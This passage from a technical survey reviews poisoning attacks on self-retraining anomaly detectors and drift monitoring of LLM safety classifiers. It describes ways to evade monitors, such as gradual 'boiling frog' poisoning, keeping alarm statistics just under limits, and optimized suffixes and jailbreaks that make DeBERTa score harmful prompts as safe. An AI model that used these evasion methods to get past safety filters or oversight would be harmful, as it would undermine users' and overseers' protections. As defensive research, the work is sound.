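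When the opponent controlled all of the input and the detector held 250 points, the opponent had to overwrite 2% to 35% of the data, or roughly 5 to 88 points. The center moved about half as fast as D = i/n predicts, partly because the researchers could only approximate the ideal hostile points with real requests.

They then calculated the hostile share each exploit would need against a detector trained on 1,000 requests, and simulated the easiest and hardest cases.

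| Exploit | Distance beyond the boundary | Predicted share needed | Failed at | Succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of the 20 | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Farthest of the 20 | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The formula was therefore accurate in both cases, even though real requests may not meet its assumptions. For the halting rule, the researchers chose a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, five times the detector's initial rate. They suggest caching new data, for example for a day, so that the operator can estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from the data.

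The distances are less reassuring than the accuracy, because all 20 exploits were less than a fifth of a radius beyond the boundary. The large numbers for a displacement of 3 are therefore little evidence of this detector's safety. Its main protection was that an attacker had to supply 5% to 15% of all traffic, which is hard on a busy site but easy on a quiet one.

### Following honest drift with correct labels

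Detectors are retrained because legitimate data changes too, and another group of theorems describes how much change a learner can track. In Helmbold and Long (1994), *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, the learner predicts the label of a random item and is then told the correct label. The correct rule changes a little between items, and its drift rate Δ is the probability that the old and new rules give a random item different labels.

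The learner uses whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on the latest m examples. A rough argument shows how to choose m. Because the rule is chosen from only m examples, it has an error of about V/m, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available rules are. V is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two classes in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines in a plane. Out-of-date labels among the m examples add an error of up to about mΔ. The total, V/m + mΔ, is smallest at m = √(V/Δ), where it equals 2√(VΔ).

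The drift rate therefore has to stay below roughly ε²/V to keep the error below ε. Helmbold and Long prove that a learner can tolerate a drift rate of a constant times ε²/(V ln(1/ε)). They also prove that, for flat boundaries and boxes, no algorithm can tolerate more than a constant times ε² divided by the number of dimensions. Halving the acceptable error cuts the tolerable drift rate to about a quarter.

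In this model, an adversary can choose the whole sequence of rules, as long as they choose it before seeing the random examples. The learner can still keep up because the adversary can't falsify the labels. The centroid detector lacks this protection because it uses its own output as the correct label, so any hostile point it accepts becomes an example of normal data.

The original method needs a window suited to the drift rate. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) gives an algorithm that works without being given the rate, which may vary arbitrarily. The bound on the error is still higher when drift is faster.

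### Following honest drift without labels

In self-training, a classifier labels new items and then trains on its own labels. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies a version that repeats this at each stage of a gradual shift.

The step size matters because of the margin, the distance that training is designed to keep between the boundary and the data. If a classifier labels every item correctly with a margin γ, and each item then moves by less than γ, no item can cross the boundary, so the classifier's own labels are still correct. Retraining on those labels restores the margin, so with perfectly separable classes and unlimited data, the classifier could follow the shift forever without an error.

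If the classifier starts with some errors, they can multiply. Let ρ be the largest distance that any item moves in one step. Ignoring the additional terms for limited data and imperfect separation, the bound is

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρ/γ) × old loss

The loss is between 0 and 1 and also penalizes correct answers that are too close to the boundary. A step of half the margin gives a factor of 4, so a loss of 1% could become 4%, 16% and then 64% in three steps. Even tiny steps give a factor of 2. The real growth may be much slower, but Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss grows exponentially even with unlimited unlabeled data. In that case, a loss of 1% reaches at least 50% within 14 steps.

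They also tested the method on American high-school yearbook portraits, with a classifier that sorted them by gender. Trained on labeled photographs from 1905 to 1935, the classifier was 98% accurate on others from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%, while self-training gradually through the unlabeled photographs from the years between raised it to 84%.

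The gain disappeared without regularization, a limit on the size of the classifier's weights. An unregularized classifier already agrees with all the labels it has just produced, so training on them need not move its boundary. Gradually mixing more of the final images into the earlier ones didn't help either, because the new images were already far from the old ones. The individual items have to move in small steps, as well as the overall distribution.

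Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound under different assumptions in which errors add up instead of multiplying. After T steps with n unlabeled items each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

final error ≤ initial error + L + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

L is the total distance the distribution travels, including any change in the labels. The T/√n term is the estimation error that accumulates over T steps of n items each. Ten steps of 10,000 items contribute 0.1 times a constant. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives a bound with the same linear growth.

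The exponential example is still correct. The linear bound grows with the total distance traveled, and its constants grow with how sharply the classifier's output can change, so it can also become too large to be useful. The linear bound explains why an intermediate number of steps often works best. On four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the final error first fell and then rose as they added steps.

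An opponent who controls how the items move can exploit the same property that makes self-training work. If each step stays within the margin, the classifier will adapt to the opponent's changes as it would to natural drift, and its own labels can't be used to tell the two apart.

### The price of forgetting old data

Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, describes the same trade-off between too few samples and outdated ones for a learner that estimates a distribution. With the latest r samples, the error is roughly

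1/√r + (change in the distribution over those r samples)

If the mean drifts by 0.001 standard deviations per item and the constants are 1, the best window is about 63 items. If the drift is ten times slower, the best window is about 290 items and the error is about half as large. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a method that chooses the window from the data and doesn't need the drift rate as an input. Its error is at most a constant factor worse than the bound for the best window.

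A shorter window also makes the detector easier to attack. If an opponent controls all the input and the detector replaces its mean, moving the center by one radius takes 63 points with the shorter window and 290 with the longer one. A method that shortens its window in response to drift could make attacks even easier, since hostile drift might also shorten the window.

The conflict is much milder when the opponent supplies only a fixed share of the items, because the ceiling v/(1 − v) does not depend on n. Pushes and pulls balance at the same point in a detector that keeps all its data, so forgetting old data speeds up the attack without increasing the displacement it can eventually achieve. With 1,000 starting points and v = 5%, the expected displacement reaches 90% of the ceiling after about 2,400 new items if the detector keeps a fixed amount of data, and after about 10,300 if it keeps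 all of it.

A daily limit on the share of hostile items keeps the detector from moving far only if those items are spread out. Suppose a detector with n = 1,000 receives 20,000 items a day, 1,000 of them hostile. The hostile items move the detector's center by about 0.05 radii on average if they are mixed evenly into the day's input, but by a full radius if they are sent one after another. A daily limit of 5% therefore offers little protection by itself, and the operator needs a limit that holds over every stretch of about n items. Limits on each user's influence, such as Gmail's, serve a similar purpose.

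Barreno and colleagues note that a learner that relies more on incoming data adapts better but is easier to manipulate. They suggest testing the detector after each retraining on a set of known intrusions and random points similar to them, though they present this as an untested idea. The test would reveal a moved boundary even if scores on incoming items stayed flat, but only if the set included something close to the opponent's target.

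### Assumptions behind the limits

Some of Kloft and Laskov's assumptions favor the opponent, which makes their results conservative. Few real opponents know the exact center at every moment, and one who has to guess will waste points. The ideal hostile point may also not correspond to any valid input, as with the web requests.

It is harder to judge how well the results hold beyond the simple geometry. They extend to more complicated boundaries through kernel functions, which compare items in a transformed space, but the symmetry that the halting rule needs may fail there. The results also require a fixed radius. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* warns that if the radius updated itself, the opponent could poison it too. For detectors built on neural networks, displacement cannot simply be measured in radii, so the evidence comes mainly from experiments, including those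 on network, industrial and malware detectors.

The most restrictive assumption is that honest data does not drift, since an operator who believed this would have little reason to retrain. If the honest mean moves, v/(1 − v) can at best limit the center's distance from that mean, not its total distance from the start. The halting rule also becomes less reliable, because natural drift can raise the false-alarm rate and trigger a halt. Restoring an old center then leaves the detector even further behind the honest data.

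## Experiments on detectors that retrain on their own inputs

Researchers have tested retraining detectors that the displacement bounds don't cover by running poisoning attacks in the laboratory and counting what the retrained detectors then missed.

### Poisoning a network-traffic monitor

In 2008 and 2009, researchers at UC Berkeley and Intel attacked a monitor for backbone networks, which carry internet traffic between cities. Operators can easily measure the total traffic on each link, but a link carries many flows, each from one city to another. The monitor used only the link totals to detect abnormally large individual flows, which can be a sign of a denial-of-service attack, where someone floods a target with traffic.

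The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the main patterns of variation in data. Each five-minute measurement is a list of traffic volumes, one per link. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The first principal component is the direction in which the measurements vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The monitor treated variation along the first four components as normal. From each new measurement, it subtracted the average and then the part that lay along these components, and it raised an alarm if the squared length of the remainder exceeded a threshold.

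In effect, this detector defines normal traffic as whatever varies most in the training data. If an attacker adds irregular traffic along one route during training, traffic on that route varies more and the components rotate toward it. A later flood along the same route leaves a smaller remainder and may not trigger an alarm.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested how an attacker could weaken a detector by adding traffic to its training data. They used recorded traffic from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 nodes, training the detector on one week of traffic and simulating floods in the next. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. The miss rate doubled when the attacker's traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 4%, and it reached 24% with a 10% increase. This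 attacker could see only the traffic at the point where the added traffic entered the network. In a later version of the experiment, the same kind of attacker raised the miss rate to 28% with a 10% increase. A hypothetical attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised it to 38%.

The researchers also tried a slower attack, which they called "boiling frog". The detector now retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding any measurements it had flagged. When traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the chance of evasion reached 50% after three weeks.

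Getting the same result in a single week took an increase of about 18%. If the weekly increases compound, the links carry about 16% more traffic by the third week, not much less than 18%, though *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the reduction in added traffic as significant. The attacker's clearer advantage is that no single week stands out. At growth rates up to 5% a week, the detector discarded only about 5% of the added traffic. At 15% a week it discarded more at first, but the rejection rate fell to the same level within about a month because the detector had already learned from the traffic it let through.

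The multi-week figures come from simulated traffic with no natural drift. The real Abilene traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack. The researchers ran the single-week tests on the two weeks where the detector had performed best.

### A more robust replacement

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defense for the same detector. Ordinary PCA measures variation by variance, which squares each deviation, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE instead searches for the directions with the greatest median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. An attacker who controls fewer than half of the measurements can't push this quantity arbitrarily far. ANTIDOTE's alarm threshold also uses medians, and it allows for large remainders being more common than a bell curve predicts,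 as they were in the real traffic.

| Attack | Floods missed by the original detector | Floods missed by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Nearly as few |
| 10% more traffic for one week | 28% | About half as many |
| 2% weekly growth for ten weeks | More than 50% | Less than 20% |

When the poisoning grew by 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE's miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, as the detector recognized more of the added traffic as abnormal and excluded it from training. At 1% or 2% a week, the miss rate rose slowly and eventually seemed to level off rather than fall.

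These results may be too favorable to ANTIDOTE, because the attacks were designed to defeat ordinary PCA and none was designed specifically for ANTIDOTE. The all-knowing attacker, whose added traffic was close to the best possible against PCA, was the least effective against ANTIDOTE.

### Conflicting results on industrial detectors

Operators of industrial plants retrain detectors too, because sensor readings change over time. A common type of detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal readings, the network reconstructs similar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack.

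Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison such a detector using data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant in Singapore built for research. The dataset contains seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. They chose ten attacks in which the attacker falsifies a sensor reading, for example by reporting a low water level in a full tank so that the tank overflows. Beforehand, the attacker feeds the detector false readings that move gradually toward the final one. The detector retrains only on readings that raise no alarm, so every step has to stay below the alarm threshold.

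None of the ten attacks succeeded at full size. Kravchik and Shabtai then shrank the attacks, and four succeeded. One of those needed no poisoning, because its reconstruction error was already below the threshold. Halving the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. The researchers concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate because physical laws link the readings.

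Less than a year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai reported the opposite result on the same plant in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021). They tested seven of the original ten attacks, all on water-level sensors, and each succeeded in at least one detector setting. The simpler of their two attack methods worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and detector setting, and the more elaborate method in 20.

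| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size attacks that succeeded | 0 of 10 | 7 of 7 in at least one setting |
| Attack readings | Recorded during real attacks on the plant | Simulated by altering normal training data |
| Signals in the model | 2, then 4 in some follow-up tests | 3 or 4 |
| Scale of normal readings | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Attacker's knowledge | Complete | Complete |

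Neither the attacker's knowledge nor the number of signals can explain the difference. For two of the attacks, both studies modeled the same four signals, yet these attacks failed in 2020 even after the researchers had shrunk them and succeeded in 2021 at full size. The later detector also had a final layer that kept its output between −1 and 1, which should have made poisoning harder.

Differences in the attack data are a more likely explanation. In the 2020 recordings, one false water level reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest training value was 1. In the 2021 simulations, no false reading differed from the original by more than the width of the normal range. The recordings also include the plant's response to the attack, so other sensors may have shown unfamiliar values too, whereas in the simulations they kept their normal readings. The 2021 team simulated attacks because the recordings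 contain only the false readings, not the true values the attacker would have seen. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

Poisoning could still require a lot of data. The successful attacks on the water-plant data needed between 1 and 39 poisoned samples, each a long sequence of readings. On artificial wave-shaped signals, the attacker often needed several times as much data as the original training set. With unlimited time, the attacker could make the detector accept any reading that its final layer allowed.

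Kravchik and colleagues tested three defenses:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** Most tests used 0.2, but the threshold could go down to 0.05 without causing false alarms on this dataset. Lower thresholds forced the attacker to use more poison and made some attacks impossible.
- **Longer input sequences.** These usually required more poison too. They reduced the detector's overall accuracy score only slightly, from 0.85 to between 0.82 and 0.83.
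- **Two detectors with different sequence lengths**, where either can raise the alarm. In one test on artificial signals, poisoning the detectors separately took 8 and 5 samples, while poisoning both together took 62.

The last defense resembles the earlier advice to run two drift detectors with different windows.

### Telling hostile drift from natural drift

The detectors described so far retrain on a schedule. Other learners retrain only when a built-in drift detector signals a change. An attacker can either hide a real change from the drift detector or fake one so that the learner adapts to false data.

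Sethi and Kantardzic address the first with a system called Predict-Detect, which divides the features between two models. One makes the decisions, so an attacker can probe it, while the other stays hidden. An attacker who learns to imitate legitimate items on the visible model's features will probably get some of the hidden model's features wrong, and the two models will start to disagree. When disagreement rises, the system obtains correct labels for some items and retrains if they confirm a problem. On streams with simulated attacks, it detected the drift and recovered while using labels for less than 6% of the items on average.

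This method has a drawback even when nobody attacks, because the model that makes the decisions can't use the hidden features. Disagreement also doesn't prove hostile intent. Natural drift could affect one set of features more than the other, and the labels would show only that accuracy had fallen. If the system retrains whether the drift is natural or hostile, it may not need to tell them apart, as long as the labels are correct.

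Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) argue in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish faked changes from real ones. They propose a detector that uses a neural network that learns to reproduce its inputs and is designed to limit the influence of corrupted items. In their experiments, it was more robust to poisoning than standard drift detectors.

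Scattered corrupted items are easier to resist than a large, consistent set of false ones. If the false items look exactly like a plausible new kind of legitimate data, a detector that sees only the data has no basis for rejecting them. It needs outside information, such as trusted labels or a record of who supplied each item. A detector that is cautious about accepting new data also adapts more slowly to real changes. In experiments with three standard anomaly detectors, a defense that looked for the drift caused by poisoned points revealed attacks but made anomaly detection worse.

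### Malware classifiers paired with drift detectors

Malware classifiers become less accurate as software changes, so some researchers pair them with a drift detector that selects unusual files for a human analyst. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested whether attacks designed for the classifier also work against the pair. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware harmless and the file was not among the most drifted ones, which the analyst would inspect. In most tests the analyst inspected 500 files, out of about 6,200 new Windows programs or 4,100 new Android apps.

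Researchers at the University of Toronto tested two drift detectors. CADE uses an autoencoder to group harmless files together and malware together. It then measures how far a new file is from the center of the nearest group, relative to that group's usual spread. Transcendent measures how typical a file is of the class it seems to belong to, based on its distance from the boundary between the classes.

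When attackers modified malware without poisoning the training data, larger modifications generally worked better against the classifier alone. On Windows programs, one version of the attack succeeded about 78% of the time with small modifications and 100% of the time with the largest. Against the classifier and CADE together, success could fall again as the modifications grew, because the files started to look unlike anything in the training data. Transcendent was less sensitive to this difference, since a file far from all known examples can still be deep on the harmless side of the classifier's boundary.

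The poisoning experiment had a similar result. The attacker submitted harmless files carrying a particular pattern, so that the retrained models would associate the pattern with harmless software. Against the classifier alone, submitting more of these files helped the attack or made little difference. For one version of the attack, the success rate rose from 87% with 100 files to 91% with 1,000. But against the classifier and drift detector together, submitting more files could make the attack less successful.

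Yang and colleagues attribute this to the drift detector's autoencoder, which has to keep the poisoned files distinct enough to reconstruct them but has limited room near the center of the harmless group. As more of these files arrive, the network moves them outward, along with any malware that carries the same pattern. In one test with a small network, the malware's average distance from the center rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. In a larger network trained on the same Windows programs, the distance didn't increase overall, so an operator can't rely on this protection.

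The analyst in this experiment labels every new training file correctly, and the poisoning still works. Helmbold and Long's guarantee doesn't apply because it assumes random examples, and this attacker chooses which files the analyst labels.

The experiment covers only one round of retraining. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) considers continual learning, where a model is updated repeatedly and is meant to retain what it learned before. The paper points out a weakness in systems that store old examples and reuse them in every update. If an attacker changes the label on a stored example, the error affects every later update. A sliding window would eventually drop the bad example, but a permanent store may keep it indefinitely.

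### Assumptions about the attacker

The success rates in these experiments depend on what the researchers allowed the attacker to know and do.

| Experiment | Attacker's knowledge | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, Rubinstein and colleagues | Current traffic at one entry point | Can add traffic along one route |
| Water plant, Kravchik and Shabtai and Kravchik and colleagues | The whole detector and its retraining schedule | Can falsify a sensor's readings |
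| Malware, Yang and colleagues | 10% of the original training data | Supplies every new training file |

Theoretical work often makes similar choices. For example, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the current state of the model and its data.

Assuming that an attacker has full knowledge of the detector is a sensible way to look for weaknesses. Kravchik and colleagues also consider it realistic for industrial plants, which state-sponsored groups often target. But the success rate in such experiments doesn't measure the risk to a working system, which also depends on how often attackers gain that knowledge and access, and laboratory experiments can't estimate that. Failed attacks are also hard to interpret. The attacker in the 2020 water-plant study knew everything about the detector and failed, but the same two attack methods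 worked under the conditions of the 2021 study.

The malware attacker knew much less but had unusually broad access, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of poisoning. In practice, files from honest sources would dilute the attacker's contribution. Dilution sharply limits how far an attacker can move a centroid detector, but the malware experiment doesn't show how much it would limit this attack.

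Another limitation is that recorded data can't react to an attack. In a running plant, a false water level causes the controller to open or close valves, which changes other readings and may expose the attack. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a simulated chemical plant that responds to the false readings, and reports that the simulation highlighted how difficult it is to poison a system under active control.

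It is also unclear how poisoning interacts with natural drift. Kravchik and colleagues expect ordinary changes in a plant to make a very long poisoning attack ineffective. On the Abilene network, however, natural changes in traffic often made the detector unreliable even without an attack.

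## Experiments on fixed classifiers whose inputs are watched as a stream

An opponent can't poison a fixed classifier, and any lasting change in its scores must come from its inputs. Researchers have tested how well monitors detect these changes in industrial plants and, more recently, in safety filters.

### A water plant monitored with and without memory

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, ran an early comparison of two alarm tests on the research water plant in Singapore that later poisoning studies also used. A fixed model predicted each sensor reading from earlier readings and the commands to valves and pumps. The first test checked each reading separately and raised an alarm when the reading was too far from its prediction. The second, CUSUM, added up the deviations over time. Both had a false-alarm probability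 of 0.01.

In one stage of the plant, a pump adds acid when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops when the pH falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 damages the membranes and pipes. When the researchers made the pH sensor read falsely high, the pump kept running and both tests raised an alarm. They then made the pump ignore commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped. Only CUSUM caught this attack, because no single reading was far enough from its predicted value to trigger the other test.

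Catching a few chosen attacks is weak evidence of safety against an opponent who knows the model, the test and the alarm limit. That opponent can avoid detection entirely by keeping the test statistic just below the limit. Urbina and colleagues therefore measured the largest deviation that an undetected attacker could cause per unit of time, and compared it with the average time between false alarms. A better monitor allows a smaller deviation for the same average time between false alarms.

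A test without memory lets an attacker falsify every reading by the full alarm limit. Against CUSUM, the attacker can use up the limit once, but after that each reading can deviate only by the allowance, since anything more would push the total over the limit. Raising the CUSUM limit to reduce false alarms therefore gives the attacker a single extra gain, while raising the memoryless test's limit gives them more room at every step. Small deviations can still add up, because the model bases its predictions partly on earlier readings that the attacker has also falsified, so the reference moves with the stream.

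In another stage, the attacker tried to overflow a tank by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. The inlet closed when the reported level reached 0.8 meters and the tank overflowed at 1.1 meters, so the reported level had to fall 0.3 meters behind the real one. The researchers tried 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. The memoryless test prevented a spill only when its limit was so low that it raised many false alarms. CUSUM prevented a spill with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. That figure is rough because it implies only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

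On the acid stage, CUSUM slowed the attacker but couldn't stop them. The attacker needed more than 5 minutes to push the pH below 5 with the best of three plant models, and less than 3 minutes with the other two.

CUSUM also did better on recorded signals from a large US water utility, where the researchers calculated the possible attacks instead of carrying them out. In a simulated power grid, the memoryless test was better only at settings that produced a false alarm every few seconds. Neither test works against an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator, because that attacker can report exactly what the model predicts.

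### Eight hundred runs on safety classifiers

Safety classifiers estimate the probability that a prompt to a chatbot is unsafe. Leong monitored the scores of four classifiers: DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which are small models with 86 million parameters each, and the language models Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion).

Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of one shifted kind:

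- **Paraphrases:** harmful prompts that a language model had reworded.
- **Singlish:** prompts rewritten in the mixed English of Singapore.
- **Long contexts:** harmful passages inside long harmless texts.
- **Jailbreaks:** real prompts from public collections, written to get around a chatbot's safeguards.
- **Adversarial suffixes:** harmful prompts with added text that a program had optimized to make DeBERTa score them as safe.

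The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference, the first 100 or 200 scores of the same stream. The statistic is the largest difference, across all possible scores, between the share of the window and the share of the reference at or below a given score. It responds to any change in the distribution, including one that leaves the mean the same.

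The experiment tested four classifiers on five shifts with two window sizes, using 20 random draws of each combination, for a total of 800 runs. A run counted as a success if the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a paired stream of 500 harmless prompts. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. It raised an alarm at some point in all 800, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. The first alarm came before the shift in 68 runs, and the monitor raised an alarm on the paired stream in 45. These counts include 7 runs with both problems.

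The false-alarm rate (the share of paired streams with any alarm) ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. New traffic could produce a different rate, because every paired stream used the same 500 prompts, which had also helped to set the alarm limit.

The average delay was 39.7 items with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one. The delay also varied a lot between combinations of classifier and shift.

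| Mean delay in items | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long contexts | Jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Adversarial suffixes were the slowest shift to detect with DeBERTa and the fastest with Llama Guard. An operator who tested a monitor on one classifier could therefore badly misjudge its detection delay on another.

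The shortest delays are close to the minimum for a window of this size. In a related test with DeBERTa, the alarm limit was 0.29. Even if every shifted prompt scored higher than every reference prompt, each new item would raise the statistic by only about 0.01 in a 100-item window, so an alarm would take about 29 items, with some chance variation.

It is less clear why some pairings are slow. Leong found that classifiers with more variable normal scores had longer delays, with a correlation of 0.97 across the four classifiers. But the correlation was only 0.21 among six DeBERTa models, so the first result probably reflects a difference between the small classifiers and the language models. The size of the pairing effect is also uncertain. The pairing explained 18.6% of the variance in delay among the successful runs, but only 2% to 3% when Leong assigned long delays to the other 106 runs.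 The second calculation is artificial, since the monitor hadn't missed the shift in those runs.

Some of the shifted material was flawed too. In the samples that Leong reviewed, 14% to 20% of the paraphrases and 20% to 30% of the Singlish prompts were refusals from the model asked to write them. The software also cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long-context prompts. The classifiers received only harmless text in those cases, yet the monitor still raised alarms, because it was detecting unfamiliar scores whether or not the prompts were harmful.

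### Ramps and low rates

In the 800 runs, the shift was sudden and complete. In other trials, Leong raised the share of shifted prompts in the stream to a fixed level over 50 items. With DeBERTa and a 20% share of paraphrases, the window test detected the shift in 67% to 87% of streams, depending on how Leong set the alarm limit, and a conformal test martingale detected it in 93%. With Llama Guard at the same share, the window test detected the shift in 97% of streams and the martingale in only 13%.

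The size of the reference set mattered as much as the choice of test. In another ramp trial, with a 30% share of paraphrases, a betting test with 500 reference scores detected the drift in all 10 streams, while the window test, with 100 reference scores, detected it in only 4. When both used the same 500 scores, the window test also detected the drift in all 10 streams, and did so sooner, after an average of 72 items compared with 123. A larger reference set has less sampling error, which allowed a lower alarm limit. Leong withdrew an earlier claim that the betting test was better at detecting weak shifts.

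That was one of nineteen corrections in the revised paper, two of which fixed programming errors. The first error inflated the window test's statistic when many scores were equal. Leong repeated all 800 runs with the corrected code, and the number of successes rose only from 693 to 694. The second error broke the rule that a betting test must choose each stake using only earlier scores. In a simulation with no change, a version that also used the current score raised a false alarm in 40% of 500-item streams, compared with 0.7% for the corrected version. None of the published results came from the faulty version, but the same error could cause many false alarms in other implementations.

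With a longer ramp of 200 items, the window test's delay rose from 94 items to 210, and the test missed the drift in one stream in ten. Even this ramp is only twice as long as the window, so the trials don't test the theory's predictions for drifts that last thousands of items.

Leong also simulated an opponent who mixes a small, constant share of paraphrased harmful prompts into a stream of 5,000 items. In the table, a monitor detects a share reliably if it raises an alarm in at least 80% of the 20 streams with that share.

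| Monitor | Lowest share detected reliably | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window test, 100 items | 20% | 365 items | 1,421, with 55% of streams detected |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 | 97 |

The window test is weak because it uses only the items in the current window. If 4% of items are harmful, a window of 100 contains about four of them, which can raise the statistic by only about 0.04. The next window contains about four more, but the test no longer counts the first four. CUSUM and EWMA carry some of that evidence forward. They might detect shares even smaller than 4%, the lowest that Leong tried.

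With a delay of 931 items, about 37 harmful prompts still get through before the alarm. When harmful prompts make up 12% of the stream, CUSUM's delay is 88 items and about 11 get through. An opponent who needs only a few successes could finish before any of these monitors responds.

The simulation made detection easier for all three monitors. Leong drew the shifted scores from a bell curve fitted to DeBERTa's scores on paraphrases, rather than using the measured scores, and started each monitor at the moment the contamination began. The window test raised false alarms on 8% of unshifted streams, CUSUM on 6% and EWMA on 4%. This difference favored the window test, so it can't explain why that test did worst.

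### Harmless variety

All of these trials used harmless prompts from a single dataset. Real users also ask for code, stories and general advice, and a classifier may score each kind of request slightly differently even if all are safe. To test this, Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources and scored them with DeBERTa. The window test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, the 5.4-fold increase mentioned earlier. Recalibration on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

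Two runs of nominally the same experiment gave contradictory results for CUSUM. The false-alarm rate rose to about 100% in one run but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in the other. Leong didn't find out why and doesn't claim that CUSUM is robust to mixed traffic.

This makes the 4% result hard to apply. A monitor that can detect a 4% share of harmful prompts might also raise an alarm if a few percent more users started asking for short stories. Creative writing was the main cause of the window test's extra false alarms, even though the experiment left out the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly scored as unsafe. With those prompts included, ordinary traffic would probably differ even more from the reference.

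After a genuine alarm, an operator still has to decide which verdicts to trust, usually without new labels. Leong tested conformal prediction, in which the classifier returns a set of possible labels and abstains unless the set contains exactly one. The sets are meant to include the correct label 90% of the time. With DeBERTa, they included it 91% of the time before the shift and about 40% of the time on paraphrased harmful prompts.

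After an alarm, the method tries to recover by giving more weight to older labeled examples that resemble the new inputs. This raised DeBERTa's share to about 79% but improved the other three classifiers by less than 2 percentage points. The weights came from a model trained to tell old inputs from new ones. For those three classifiers, that model separated the two groups perfectly, so none of the old examples counted as similar and all got the same minimum weight.

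Compressing the classifier's internal features to 32 numbers made the weights useful again. On jailbreaks, it raised the share for Llama Guard from 55.5% to 88.5%. But this was an extreme test, because all the older examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful.

### When a fooled classifier's scores look normal

A monitor that uses only a classifier's scores can't detect harmful inputs that the classifier scores like harmless ones. Leong showed this with 22 harmful prompts whose optimized suffixes had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa gave most of them scores of about 0.01, close to its normal scores, and the monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. Replacing the window test with CUSUM or a martingale wouldn't help, because no statistic can separate two streams whose scores follow the same pattern.

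Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for its reference prompts. A monitor of its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. All 40 runs reused the same 22 prompts, so the counts are not a general detection rate. The 1,000-character limit also removed the suffix from four of the prompts, which DeBERTa then recognized as unsafe.

An operator can use this difference by running two classifiers on every item and looking for disagreement. The Predict-Detect system described earlier worked similarly, but it had to hide some features from the model that made the decisions, whereas here both classifiers can use the whole input.

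To measure how much a second classifier helps, Leong ran the suffix attack on 100 prompts, after which DeBERTa scored 49 of them as safe. The check flagged a prompt if the two classifiers' scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean prompts. With Llama Guard as the second classifier, it flagged 37 of the 49. With Text-Moderation it flagged 46, and with both it flagged 48. Adding ShieldGemma did not increase that number.

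When random suffixes of the same length replaced the optimized ones, disagreement with Llama Guard flagged only 6 of the 49 prompts, so the check wasn't just detecting strange text. Text-Moderation did best even though it has the same architecture as DeBERTa. In this small comparison, it seems to have been enough that the attack hadn't targeted the second classifier.

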